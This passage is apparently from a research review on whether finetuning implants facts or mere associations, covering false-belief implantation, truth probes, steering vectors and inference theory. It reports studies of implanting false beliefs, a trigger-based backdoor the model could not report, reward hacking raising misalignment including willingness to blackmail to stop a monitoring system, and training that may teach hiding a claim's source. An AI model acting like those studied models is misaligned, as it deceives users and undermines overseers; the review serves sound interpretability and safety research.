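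This is good evidence that finetuning has a more lasting effect than prompting, but weaker evidence that the model uses a fact. One claim was that Kansas voters narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, when they actually rejected it. In the debate, Claude argued that a 52–48 result could not have had such immediate legal effects. The model defended the result by citing high rural turnout and the campaign's moderate message, both of which are in the invented account. Every challenge repeated the amendment and the margin, so word association would keep bringing up the same material. Telling a model to reason from first principles doesn't help much with this claim either, because nobody can deduce the result of a vote.

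The same problem affects a test that surrounded each question with up to ten distracting clauses. The distractions did not reduce belief, which the researchers took as evidence against a simple reflex triggered by a keyword, but the keywords were still in the question.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing, was allowed to write up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, and it changed sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice and still chose 450°F, so there it did more than produce the only number it associated with baking.

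Beliefs weakened much more when a simulated web search returned the true account. But the original model also adopted the false account when a search returned it, so the result is better evidence of how far models trust search results than of how firmly they hold implanted beliefs.

In another test, the researchers told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true, then put it in situations where acting on the claim would cause real harm. It gave the false answer much less often in those situations than the finetuned models did, at least for subtle claims and for events before the cutoff. The finetuned models were therefore probably not just pretending that the claims were true.

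The team also began every training document with a warning that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The warning reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in other claims, even when it listed which parts were untrue. The model could recognise the warning when asked about it. This matches the pattern in gabeorosan's experiments, and either word association or the training objective could again explain it.

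A different kind of training did prevent belief. The researchers finetuned the model on conversations whose system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed that prompt, the model stopped asserting the claim. These conversations put the same key words together, so a model that learned only which words occur together should have learned the claim anyway. Association could still explain the result if the model had linked the claim to the instruction to pretend, which was missing from the test.

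### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

The model finetuned on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the error in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

The likely reason is that finetuning adds a new answer without removing the old one. Pretraining data includes a huge number of textbooks, worked problems and descriptions of orbits that fit the inverse-square law. A question about the force between two masses resembles the new documents, so the model gives the new answer. A request to look for mistakes makes the model compare the law with the rest of its physics, almost all of which supports the old answer. The model has much less to compare with a claim about a recent event.

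Other results fit this explanation. Before finetuning, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This probability predicted how well finetuning would implant the claim, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. When the researchers gave finetuned models the complete true and false accounts and asked which was correct, the models mostly didn't choose the false account for egregious claims.

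A model that used one stored fact about gravity in all its reasoning should give the same answer whether it is solving a problem or checking a text. If its answer changes with the task, that doesn't show that it learned only associations, because it may have stored two conflicting laws, each as a real relation between force and distance. The prompt may determine which law it retrieves.

Slocum and colleagues found that larger models usually believed implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. The models they tested, up to GPT-4.1, are now well behind the best, so it is uncertain whether claims would be harder to implant in current models.

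### Truth probes

Slocum and colleagues used probes to examine internal representations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something about a text from a model's activations, in this case whether a statement is true. They trained one on 200 true and false statements about what category something belongs to, such as whether a named airline is a company, and then applied it to the false claims and their true counterparts.

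In models finetuned on documents, the probe mostly classified the false claims as true and the true ones as false, except for the most egregious claims. It did the same for prompted models, but these often abandoned the claims when challenged, so the probe's result is not evidence of a stable belief. The probe may detect what the model would assert in its current context.

They also ran a stricter test for any consistent difference between implanted false claims and real knowledge. They used synthetic documents to implant 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. Then they trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. Because some of the implanted claims were true, a probe could not succeed just by detecting material from synthetic documents. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all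 the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a claim that the probe can identify. The researchers broke one probe down into more interpretable parts and found that it relied partly on whether something was hypothetical or unusual. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web text did, so the probe may have picked up on their style. If the probe can't identify a claim, the model still may not be able to use it. The claim could look like a true statement internally only because its words have become a familiar combination.

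### How often the claim comes up elsewhere

If finetuning creates broad associations, models should also bring up the implanted claim when it isn't relevant. This happened when Slocum and colleagues trained only on the synthetic documents. One model had learned that an expert committee unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and it mentioned the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy.

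The researchers also told models that they had recently learned some information and asked what it was. The models named the implanted claim about equally often whether the question called this information true or false. The topic seems to have become prominent whether or not the models treated the claim as a fact.

The web text and document prefixes in the standard recipe reduced these intrusions, and belief scores stayed high. This suggests that a model can pass the tests without associating the claim with everything. But Højmark and colleagues' models acted on implanted preferences more often when trained without the web text and prefixes, so some apparent use of a fact may depend on the topic being unusually prominent.

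### One model for any claim in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for each set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its system prompt. Each training document followed a tag containing the claim it supported. They trained their main version of Qwen3-8B on nearly 500,000 documents about 1,025 claims, then tested it on claims that were not in its training documents.

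The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that follow the claim without mentioning the tag or prompt as its source, either in the answer or in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about unseen claims, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

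On questions about consequences and numerical estimates, the model did nearly as well as models finetuned on the specific claim, except for events after the knowledge cutoff. It was more likely than those models to cite the prompt in practical tasks and to give way when a user challenged it. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed the claims about 90% of the time, but it followed them without citing the prompt no more than 20% of the time.

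The training documents never mentioned the test claims, so the model could not have learned word associations for them during finetuning. It also didn't have to store the claims, because they were in the prompt. It learned to treat whatever the tag contained as known fact. A model can therefore pass several tests of belief depth without having the claim in its weights, which makes those tests weaker evidence about what ordinary finetuning stores.

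Some of its answers clearly depend on the stated claim, but others do not. Given the claim that Apple was founded in 1995, the model took the current year to be 2023 and concluded that the company was 28 years old. When the tag stated that a telescope had found a planet with oceans orbiting Proxima Centauri, a model trained in the same way calculated that a probe travelling at a fifth of the speed of light would need about 21 years to get there. The automatic judge counted this as belief, but the answer depends only on the distance to the star, not on whether the planet exists.

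### Training against the measure of belief

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the claim without mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate, which matched that of ordinary document finetuning on some tests. They warn that the higher scores are harder to trust, because the reward was almost the same as their measure of belief. The model may only have learned not to reveal where it got the claim. In one failed run, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning.

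As a check that doesn't rely on the model's answers, they used a Jacobian lens. This method estimates how activations in the middle layers will affect the final output, and translates them into the words they make more likely. The researchers looked at the ten highest-ranked words and counted those related to falsity, such as "wrong" and "mistaken", including Chinese equivalents. These are the average counts just after the model had read the claim:

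| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Finetuned on one claim | The same claim | 0.006 |
| Finetuned on one claim | Other false claims | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | Unseen false claims | 0.013 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True claims | 0.010 |

By this measure, the model trained to believe the tag did not register false claims as false. The results were similar when the researchers fitted a new lens to each trained model, so a failure of the original lens does not explain them.

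However, training also made the models less likely to flag falsehoods elsewhere. For false statements in the system prompt but outside the tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to just over 0.3 in the trained ones. Before reinforcement learning, a claim's count also had almost no correlation (+0.03) with how often the model still asserted the claim after two rounds of push-back. After reinforcement learning, the correlation was moderate and in the expected direction (−0.37). A low count shows at most that the model isn't treating the claim as false, which could be because it has no opinion about it.

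Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. On average, the original Qwen3-8B gave the invented things about a 1% probability of being real. After ordinary document finetuning on a single false claim, the average was 34%, though the claims were unrelated to these things. The model trained to believe the tag gave 12%. Finetuning on confident documents about something untrue seems to make a model more credulous in general, which could also raise its belief scores in all these tests. Researchers could measure this effect with a control model finetuned on the same number of documents about a different false claim.

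### Implanted beliefs and later training

A belief should also affect what a model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, September 2026) tested this with reward hacking. Earlier research had found that models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can become misaligned more broadly, for example by deceiving users or helping with harmful requests. Developers can often prevent this by stating in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this case, a method called inoculation prompting. The idea is that a model with permission to cheat is less likely to learn that it is a model that misbehaves.

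Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could have the same effect in advance. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. The documents totalled 200 million tokens, ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used for one claim. The finetuned model expressed the belief far more often than the original model on every test, including those with adversarial prompts and debates. It also judged examples of cheating from its own training more favourably.

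They then trained the original model and the document-trained model on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Their misalignment score combines ten measures and runs from 0 to 1. After this training, the original model scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs, and the document-trained model scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in four. Inoculation prompts kept the original model's score close to that of models that never learned to cheat.

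Part of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning. The documents alone had raised the score on one measure, which tests whether a model will use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, from about 0 to about 0.9. These are the average scores without that measure:

| Starting model | Before learning to cheat | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
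| Trained on documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

By this measure, the documents made the later training about four times as harmful, even though the model had seemed to accept that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining creates a strong link between reward hacking and misbehaviour. The documents changed what the model said about reward hacking but didn't break that link, and may have strengthened it.

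The documents and the prompts differed slightly in content. A sample document praises AI systems that find loopholes and *report* them rather than exploit them silently, but the coding tasks rewarded cheating whether or not the model reported it. A model that had understood the document precisely might therefore regard its own cheating as bad. The document-trained model's more favourable view of its own cheating counts against this possibility but doesn't rule it out. The prompts gave permission for the exact behaviour that the training rewarded, and they stayed in view throughout training, while the document-trained model had to recall what it had read. Putting an extract from the documents in the prompt would make the comparison fairer.

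Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific forms of cheating might have worked better. They also tested only one model on one set of coding tasks, and used far less text than pretraining does.

In a second experiment, documents did affect the results of later training. About 19,000 documents claimed that AI systems that reward hack tend to be consequentialists, meaning they judge actions by their results. After a model trained on these documents learned to cheat on coding tasks, it gave consequentialist reasons for its answers to moral questions much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association that carries through later training, but do not easily override an old one.

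The second experiment shows that implanted material can do more than supply phrases for an answer, because the coding tasks and the moral questions had no subject matter in common. But the experiment is better evidence for association or imitation than for the use of a fact. "Reward hackers tend to be consequentialists" is a reason to expect consequentialist reasoning from a model that cheats, but not a reason for the model to adopt it. The result makes more sense if the documents had linked two traits of one character, so that training the model in the first trait brought out the second.

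For the inoculation documents to work, the model had to conclude instead that cheating with permission doesn't reflect badly on the one who cheats. They didn't work, as one would expect if document finetuning mostly teaches a wide range of associations. This conclusion is tentative because the documents and the prompts differed in content. A more direct test would use documents that mention reward hacking and consequentialism together just as often, but state that reward hackers *reject* consequentialism. If a model trained on them still became more consequentialist after learning to cheat, it would be following the association rather than the claim.

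## What finetuning changes inside the model

The experiments so far mostly use a model's answers to infer what it learned. Researchers can also compare a model's internals before and after finetuning. Resetting layers gave a rough idea of where new facts are stored, and truth probes tested whether an implanted claim looks like a true statement, but neither method shows what finetuning added. For a few out-of-context tasks, most of the change amounts to a steering vector, a fixed direction that the model adds to its activations, pushing its output towards some concept.

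### Inferring a hidden city or function

Most of these tasks come from *Connecting the Dots*, by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024). They finetuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a city labelled, for example, "City 50337", then asked what City 50337 was. The answer was Paris, but no training example identified it. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not guess from nearby cities. They also added noise to the distances so they would not match figures the model had memorized. On average, the model named the right city 56% of the time. When asked to choose a typical food of the city from options that included foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer a 57% probability.

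In another task, the model saw inputs and outputs of functions with meaningless six-letter names. For example, one function turned 19 into 6. The model then had to write the function's definition, in this case dividing by three and rounding down. It correctly defined most of the simple functions but struggled with more complex ones.

These tasks differ from the described-chatbot tasks, in which Pangolin's documents state the fact and the model has to act on it. Here the documents contain only evidence, and the model has to work out the fact and state it. What researchers find inside models trained on these tasks therefore applies to Pangolin only by analogy. The tasks do rule out the simplest kind of word association, because "City 50337" never appears with "Paris" in training.

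### Finding the added vector

Atticus Wang, Joshua Engels and colleagues looked for the internal change in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, published in July 2025. They finetuned Google's Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains two small extra matrices, *A* and *B*. If *W* is an original weight matrix and *x* is its input at some token, the new output is

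*Wx* + *c* · *BAx*,

where *c* is a constant. The added part, *BAx*, can be different for every token. The researchers placed these matrices in a single layer and then checked whether the added part varied:

1. They recorded the added vector at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson chasing a fleet.
2. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair. This is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Ignoring the sign, it was almost always close to 1, so the added vectors lay along one line even in text about Nelson.
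3. They extracted that direction by averaging the vectors or by taking their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most.
4. They removed the LoRA matrices, added a fixed amount of this direction to the original model and repeated the test.

On the function 3*x* + 2, the extracted vectors worked, but less well and less consistently than LoRA, so they account for much but not quite all of what LoRA learned. The sign and size of LoRA's addition could still vary between tokens, which a fixed vector can't capture.

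The researchers also trained a steering vector directly, starting from random numbers and changing nothing else in the model. These are the results by task:

| Task | Training examples | Test | Best layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe choices | Choices that are always risky, or always safe, without labels | Describe its own attitude to risk | 22 | One-layer LoRA matched LoRA on all layers; the trained vector did at least as well |
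| Function 3*x* + 2 | Inputs and outputs | Describe the function | 2 | LoRA on all layers failed; one-layer LoRA and the trained vector worked |
| Hidden city (Tokyo) | Distances and directions | Name the city and answer questions about it | 15 | LoRA on all layers failed; one-layer LoRA and the trained vector partly worked |
| Risk backdoor | Risky choices after a trigger, safe ones otherwise | Report that it has a backdoor | – | Every method failed |

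On the city and function tasks, LoRA on all layers barely generalized, and the researchers suspect overfitting. For these tasks, the steering-vector account therefore describes only finetuning that they confined to one layer. Ordinary finetuning usually changes many layers, and GPT-3.5 learned both kinds of task through OpenAI's finetuning service, whose method is unknown.

For these two tasks, the researchers also added the trained vector only at the tokens of the made-up name. That makes the vector a link from one name to one concept, much like the link from "Pangolin" to "German" that word association needs. For the risk task, they added the vector at the last token before the answer, regardless of the question.

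Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the result to two other tasks. One model learned to write insecure code. Others learned to play a game in which the model tries to get a person to say a secret word. The researchers then asked each model about its own behaviour. These are the shares of answers that described it correctly:

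| What they added | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word game, "ring" | Word game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Smallest possible LoRA, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Vector extracted from the smallest LoRA | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The smallest possible LoRA has a *B* with one column, so by design everything it adds points along that column. The table shows that this one direction is enough for most of the effect, and that adding a constant amount works about as well as letting the amount vary.

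Some of the test questions are easy to pass by word association. In one, the model must say in a single word whether it prefers risk or safety, so a vector that only made the word "risk" more likely would produce the right answer. Word association is a weaker explanation when the model rates its own appetite for risk from 0 to 100, because the answer is a number. It would also be useful to ask which of the two the model *avoids*. If it still answered "risk", the vector would be promoting a word rather than carrying information about the model.

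### The backdoor that the model could not report

Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector and added it every time, at the same position. With it, the model did the backdoor task almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. This is surprising because the task requires the model to behave differently depending on whether a trigger is in the prompt.

The researchers suggest that the trigger's tokens may already carry something that points towards risk, and that the vector could make the last token attend to them, meaning that it draws information from them. The risky direction would then reach the answer only when the trigger is present. When the researchers restored the original model's attention queries, which help determine which earlier tokens a token draws information from, the trigger stopped working. They call this preliminary evidence.

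However, the model did not report having a backdoor. It did worse on these questions than the original Gemma, whether the researchers used LoRA or a steering vector. Since LoRA failed too, this result doesn't show that a steering vector can't do the task. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, which covers the same experiments, suggests that Gemma 3 may be too small or that the original success with another model was due to chance.

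This failure also shows that a model can learn a behaviour without being able to describe it, much as the chatbot models could recall a description without acting on it. One vector was enough to produce the behaviour, but it didn't enable the model to answer a question about the trigger.

### Activating a concept the model already has

Wang and colleagues offer a hypothesis, which they call fuzzy, that the original model already represents concepts such as Tokyo or caution, and that its later layers already use those representations to answer many kinds of questions. On this account, finetuning finds a vector that activates the relevant representation. The model could already talk about Tokyo's food, and the only change is that "City 50337" now activates its representation of Tokyo.

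If this is right, the model does more than repeat words, because a link to the concept of Tokyo lets it answer questions about Japan, food or language that are unrelated to the distances it trained on. But it may not infer the answer from those distances when someone asks. Finetuning has already linked them to Tokyo, so the model only has to recall what it knows about the city.

The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. The researchers translated the extracted vectors into the words they most directly promote. For the model that learned to make safe choices, the words included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also the unrelated word "clarinet". For Tokyo, the list was meaningless, with entries such as "teger" and "URI".

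They also built a vector for a hidden city by subtracting the activations for its made-up name from those for its real name. In early layers, this vector worked too. But the trained vectors hardly resembled it, and they hardly resembled each other even when the training runs differed only in their random starting point. So many different vectors can produce the same behaviour, and most of them don't resemble the model's usual representation of the city. They might still activate that representation in later layers, but the researchers did not show this.

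*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives some indirect support for the idea that finetuning relies on concepts the model already has. It finetunes versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining on the city and function tasks, and finds that success depends on the version. The paper conjectures that this is because the representations these tasks rely on can suddenly break or recover during pretraining. In a related test, in which models learn to write insecure code, the same finetuning made some versions more misaligned and others slightly safer.

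### Whether to call it reasoning

A commenter named Steven made a similar argument under the Alignment Forum post in which Treutlein and colleagues announced their paper. In his account, if the hidden function subtracts 176, early layers process the function's name, slightly later layers reach a state equivalent to the idea of "*x* − 176", and the remaining layers use that idea to infer and output the answer. Steven thinks all of this exists before finetuning except the link from the name to the idea, which each training step strengthens a little. On this view the results are unsurprising, and "reasoning" is a questionable word for them unless every token a model writes counts as reasoning.

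Someone replied in the thread that this could explain the results, but that the models predicted the functions' outputs much more reliably than they could define the functions. Learning to predict the training data therefore doesn't automatically give a model a concept it can put into words.

Another comment reports that, across models and functions, accuracy on inputs outside the training range had a correlation of only about 0.16 with accuracy at writing the definition. The correlation would probably be much stronger if a single concept produced both the predictions and the definitions. The models may have learned to predict the outputs partly in some other way. Arithmetic mistakes on unfamiliar numbers could also weaken the correlation, so this result doesn't refute Steven's account, but it suggests that the account is incomplete.

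When the inference happens matters more here than whether it is called "reasoning". Evans applies his point about reasoning during training to some inductive tasks, where the model finds a shorter way to represent the data. The best evidence for this in *Connecting the Dots* comes from a task about biased coins. Models trained on single coin flips gave a higher probability to a bias of 0.8 when their coin had that bias than when its bias was 0.7. This difference was reliable enough to tell the two groups apart in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models. *Connecting the Dots* calculates that distinguishing these biases with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. It seems unlikely that a model recalls and counts that many flips while answering one question.

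Treutlein and colleagues also tried putting up to 200 training examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities or the coins, so they conclude that after finetuning it probably doesn't recall training examples and infer the answer from them at test time. That seems right for those tasks but is less clear for functions, where the model did learn something from examples in the prompt.

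### Teaching an order to new tokens

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) separated training from answering more strictly by adding new tokens to a model and training only their embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token when the model reads it. Every other weight stayed fixed, so the model could learn only what the new tokens were like, not a new procedure.

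In one experiment, a model was trained on yes-or-no questions about the order of ten new tokens. Each training question asked whether one token was smaller than its neighbour, and the test questions compared tokens further apart. If the model has learned that *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, it should also be able to tell that *a* < *c*. An earlier version of *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* gives scores for each distance. With only these minimal facts, Llama 3 8B scored at least 97%, but it had learned to answer "yes" to everything. The second column below is for a fairer version, in which the training data also contained questions with the answer "no". Guessing would give 50%. The last column, which is not in the paper, counts pairs.

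| Steps apart | Accuracy | Pairs that include the first or last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 2 of 8 |
| 3 | 55% | 2 of 7 |
| 4 | 61% | 2 of 6 |
| 5 | 65% | 2 of 5 |
| 6 | 65% | 2 of 4 |
| 7 | 76% | 2 of 3 |
| 8 | 90% | 2 of 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 of 1 |

The model did better as the chain of facts got longer, whereas a model that worked through the chain should do worse. Shaki and colleagues suggest that training had arranged the tokens roughly as it arranges numbers. If each token is a little further along a line than the one before, tokens nine steps apart are easier to compare than neighbours. The embeddings did form a pattern like that of the numbers from 0 to 99, though it was visible only after averaging ten training runs. They conclude that the core reasoning happens during training rather than when the model answers.

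The last column suggests a simpler explanation for part of this result. In the training facts, the first token is always the smaller of the two being compared, and the last is always the larger. A model that had learned only this could answer every question about tokens eight or nine steps apart without knowing the order of the other eight tokens. Scores for pairs that include neither the first nor the last token would show how much of the order the model had learned. At two to five steps, where most pairs are of this kind, accuracy was only slightly better than guessing.

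If the model learned the whole order in training, it would still have to compare two positions when asked, but that one short step would replace a long chain of inference. Training also didn't help with every relation. For equality, accuracy fell from 57% at two steps to 45% at four.

### One mechanism for correct and false conclusions

Huang and colleagues have a theory of how training can lead a model to infer facts that its training documents don't state. For example, a model might be trained on where many invented people live and, for a few of them, which language they speak. Everyone in Paris whose language is given speaks French. When the model then learns that Raul lives in Paris, it infers that he speaks French. The same process can produce unjustified inferences. If the training data instead covers programming languages, and everyone in Raul's city whose programming language is given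 writes Java, the model infers that Raul writes Java too, although where people live doesn't determine which programming language they use.

They tested five models on data of this kind, with five pairs of facts and implications in each set. The training data included the implication for 20% of the people, and the model had to produce it for the rest. Each score is the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is the most probable.

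| Model | City and its language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

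The real pairs were easy for every model, presumably because pretraining had already linked Paris to French. Most models also learned some of the arbitrary pairs, but far less reliably. A model that had learned only that the answer was a colour, and guessed among the five colours, would average 2. Several scores on the arbitrary pairs are close to that, and three are worse.

The researchers call these false conclusions "hallucination", which is also a little harsh. If everyone you know about in a city writes Java, it is reasonable to guess that the next resident does too. The model's mistake is failing to discount a pattern that has no plausible cause.

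To explain the behaviour, Huang and colleagues analysed a very small transformer with one attention layer. Its score for an answer is the sum of a weight from the person's name and a weight from the relation, such as "speaks". In a real transformer, these weights come from multiplying the value matrix, which extracts information from a token, and the output matrix, which passes it on. Theorists often merge the two into one matrix because it can represent the same functions, but the two versions learn differently. In an experiment with facts about 80 people, both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with two matrices could supply the missing implications.

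A case with four people shows why. Anna lives in Paris and speaks French, and Ben lives in Tokyo and speaks Japanese. The training data gives only the cities of Raul (Paris) and Carla (Tokyo). Huang and colleagues' formula gives the weights for two matrices, and a direct calculation gives those for a merged one:

| Possible answer | Anna | "speaks" | Raul, two matrices | Raul, merged | "Raul speaks", two matrices | "Raul speaks", merged |
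|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokyo | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| French | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Japanese | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With two matrices, French scores a full point higher than Japanese. The two languages tie when the matrices are merged, because nothing in training required a weight linking Raul to a language.

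Both solutions fit the training data, and training produces the one with smaller weights. For a merged matrix, size means the sum of squared weights, which is 5 if Raul's and Carla's language weights stay at zero and 6 for the other solution. For two matrices, size means the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and stays low when the columns repeat a few patterns. The norm is about 3.41 if Raul's column is a copy of Anna's and 3.65 if his language weights are zero. So training with two matrices gives Raul the same weights as Anna, including the one for French.

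Nothing in this calculation depends on what the words mean. If "French" becomes "Java", the numbers are the same. Very few examples are needed, too. The expected answer leads by at least

min(√(*m*<sub>train</sub> / *m*<sub>test</sub>), 1),

where *m*<sub>train</sub> is the number of people in each group whose implication the model has seen and *m*<sub>test</sub> is the number for whom it has to infer it. If it has seen one in five, the lead is at least 0.5. The proof covers only this small model, with fixed attention and some further conditions, so it shows how the effect can arise rather than how it arises in Llama.

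The theory weakens an argument that many of the earlier experiments rely on, which is that a model has no direct link between a name and an answer if the two never appear together in training. Raul never appears with French, but training still creates a direct link between them. When someone asks, the small model goes straight from Raul to French rather than from Raul to Paris and then from Paris to French.

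This mechanism can't explain Pangolin by itself, because it requires at least one example in which the same fact and implication appear together. No chatbot in the main experiment demonstrated German, so *m*<sub>train</sub> = 0 and the guaranteed lead is zero. The link between the label "German" and German text would have to come from pretraining.

### Internal evidence that would separate the explanations

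None of these studies examined a model trained on descriptions of a chatbot, but their methods would work for one. Researchers could finetune one copy of a model on the usual statement about Pangolin and another on the version in which it refuses to speak German. They could then extract a vector from each copy and add it to the original model wherever the name "Pangolin" appears. Both sets of documents should contain the key words equally often.

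If both vectors made the model reply in German, finetuning would have stored only a link between the name and the language, which would be evidence for word association. If one vector produced German and the other suppressed it, the vectors would encode the relation stated in the documents. The researchers would have to compare the vectors' effects rather than their directions, because Wang and colleagues found that even repeated training on the same data gives different directions.

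To rule out imitation, researchers could add the same vector when the model is not playing the role and someone asks in English which chatbot would suit a customer who reads only German. A model that uses the fact should recommend Pangolin in English, whereas a vector that only pushes the model towards German would tend to make it answer in German.

Researchers could use the alias experiment to test when the model makes the inference. While the model reads a question to "the AI assistant with a 64k context window", they could look for its internal representation of Pangolin and replace it with that of a chatbot that speaks French. If the model switched to French, that would mean it identifies the chatbot at answer time and then looks up its language. If it kept replying in German, it would more likely have a direct link from the alias to German, formed during training like the link from Raul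 to French. A model that follows a chain of associations would also switch to French, so researchers would have to combine this test with the one that reverses the statement.
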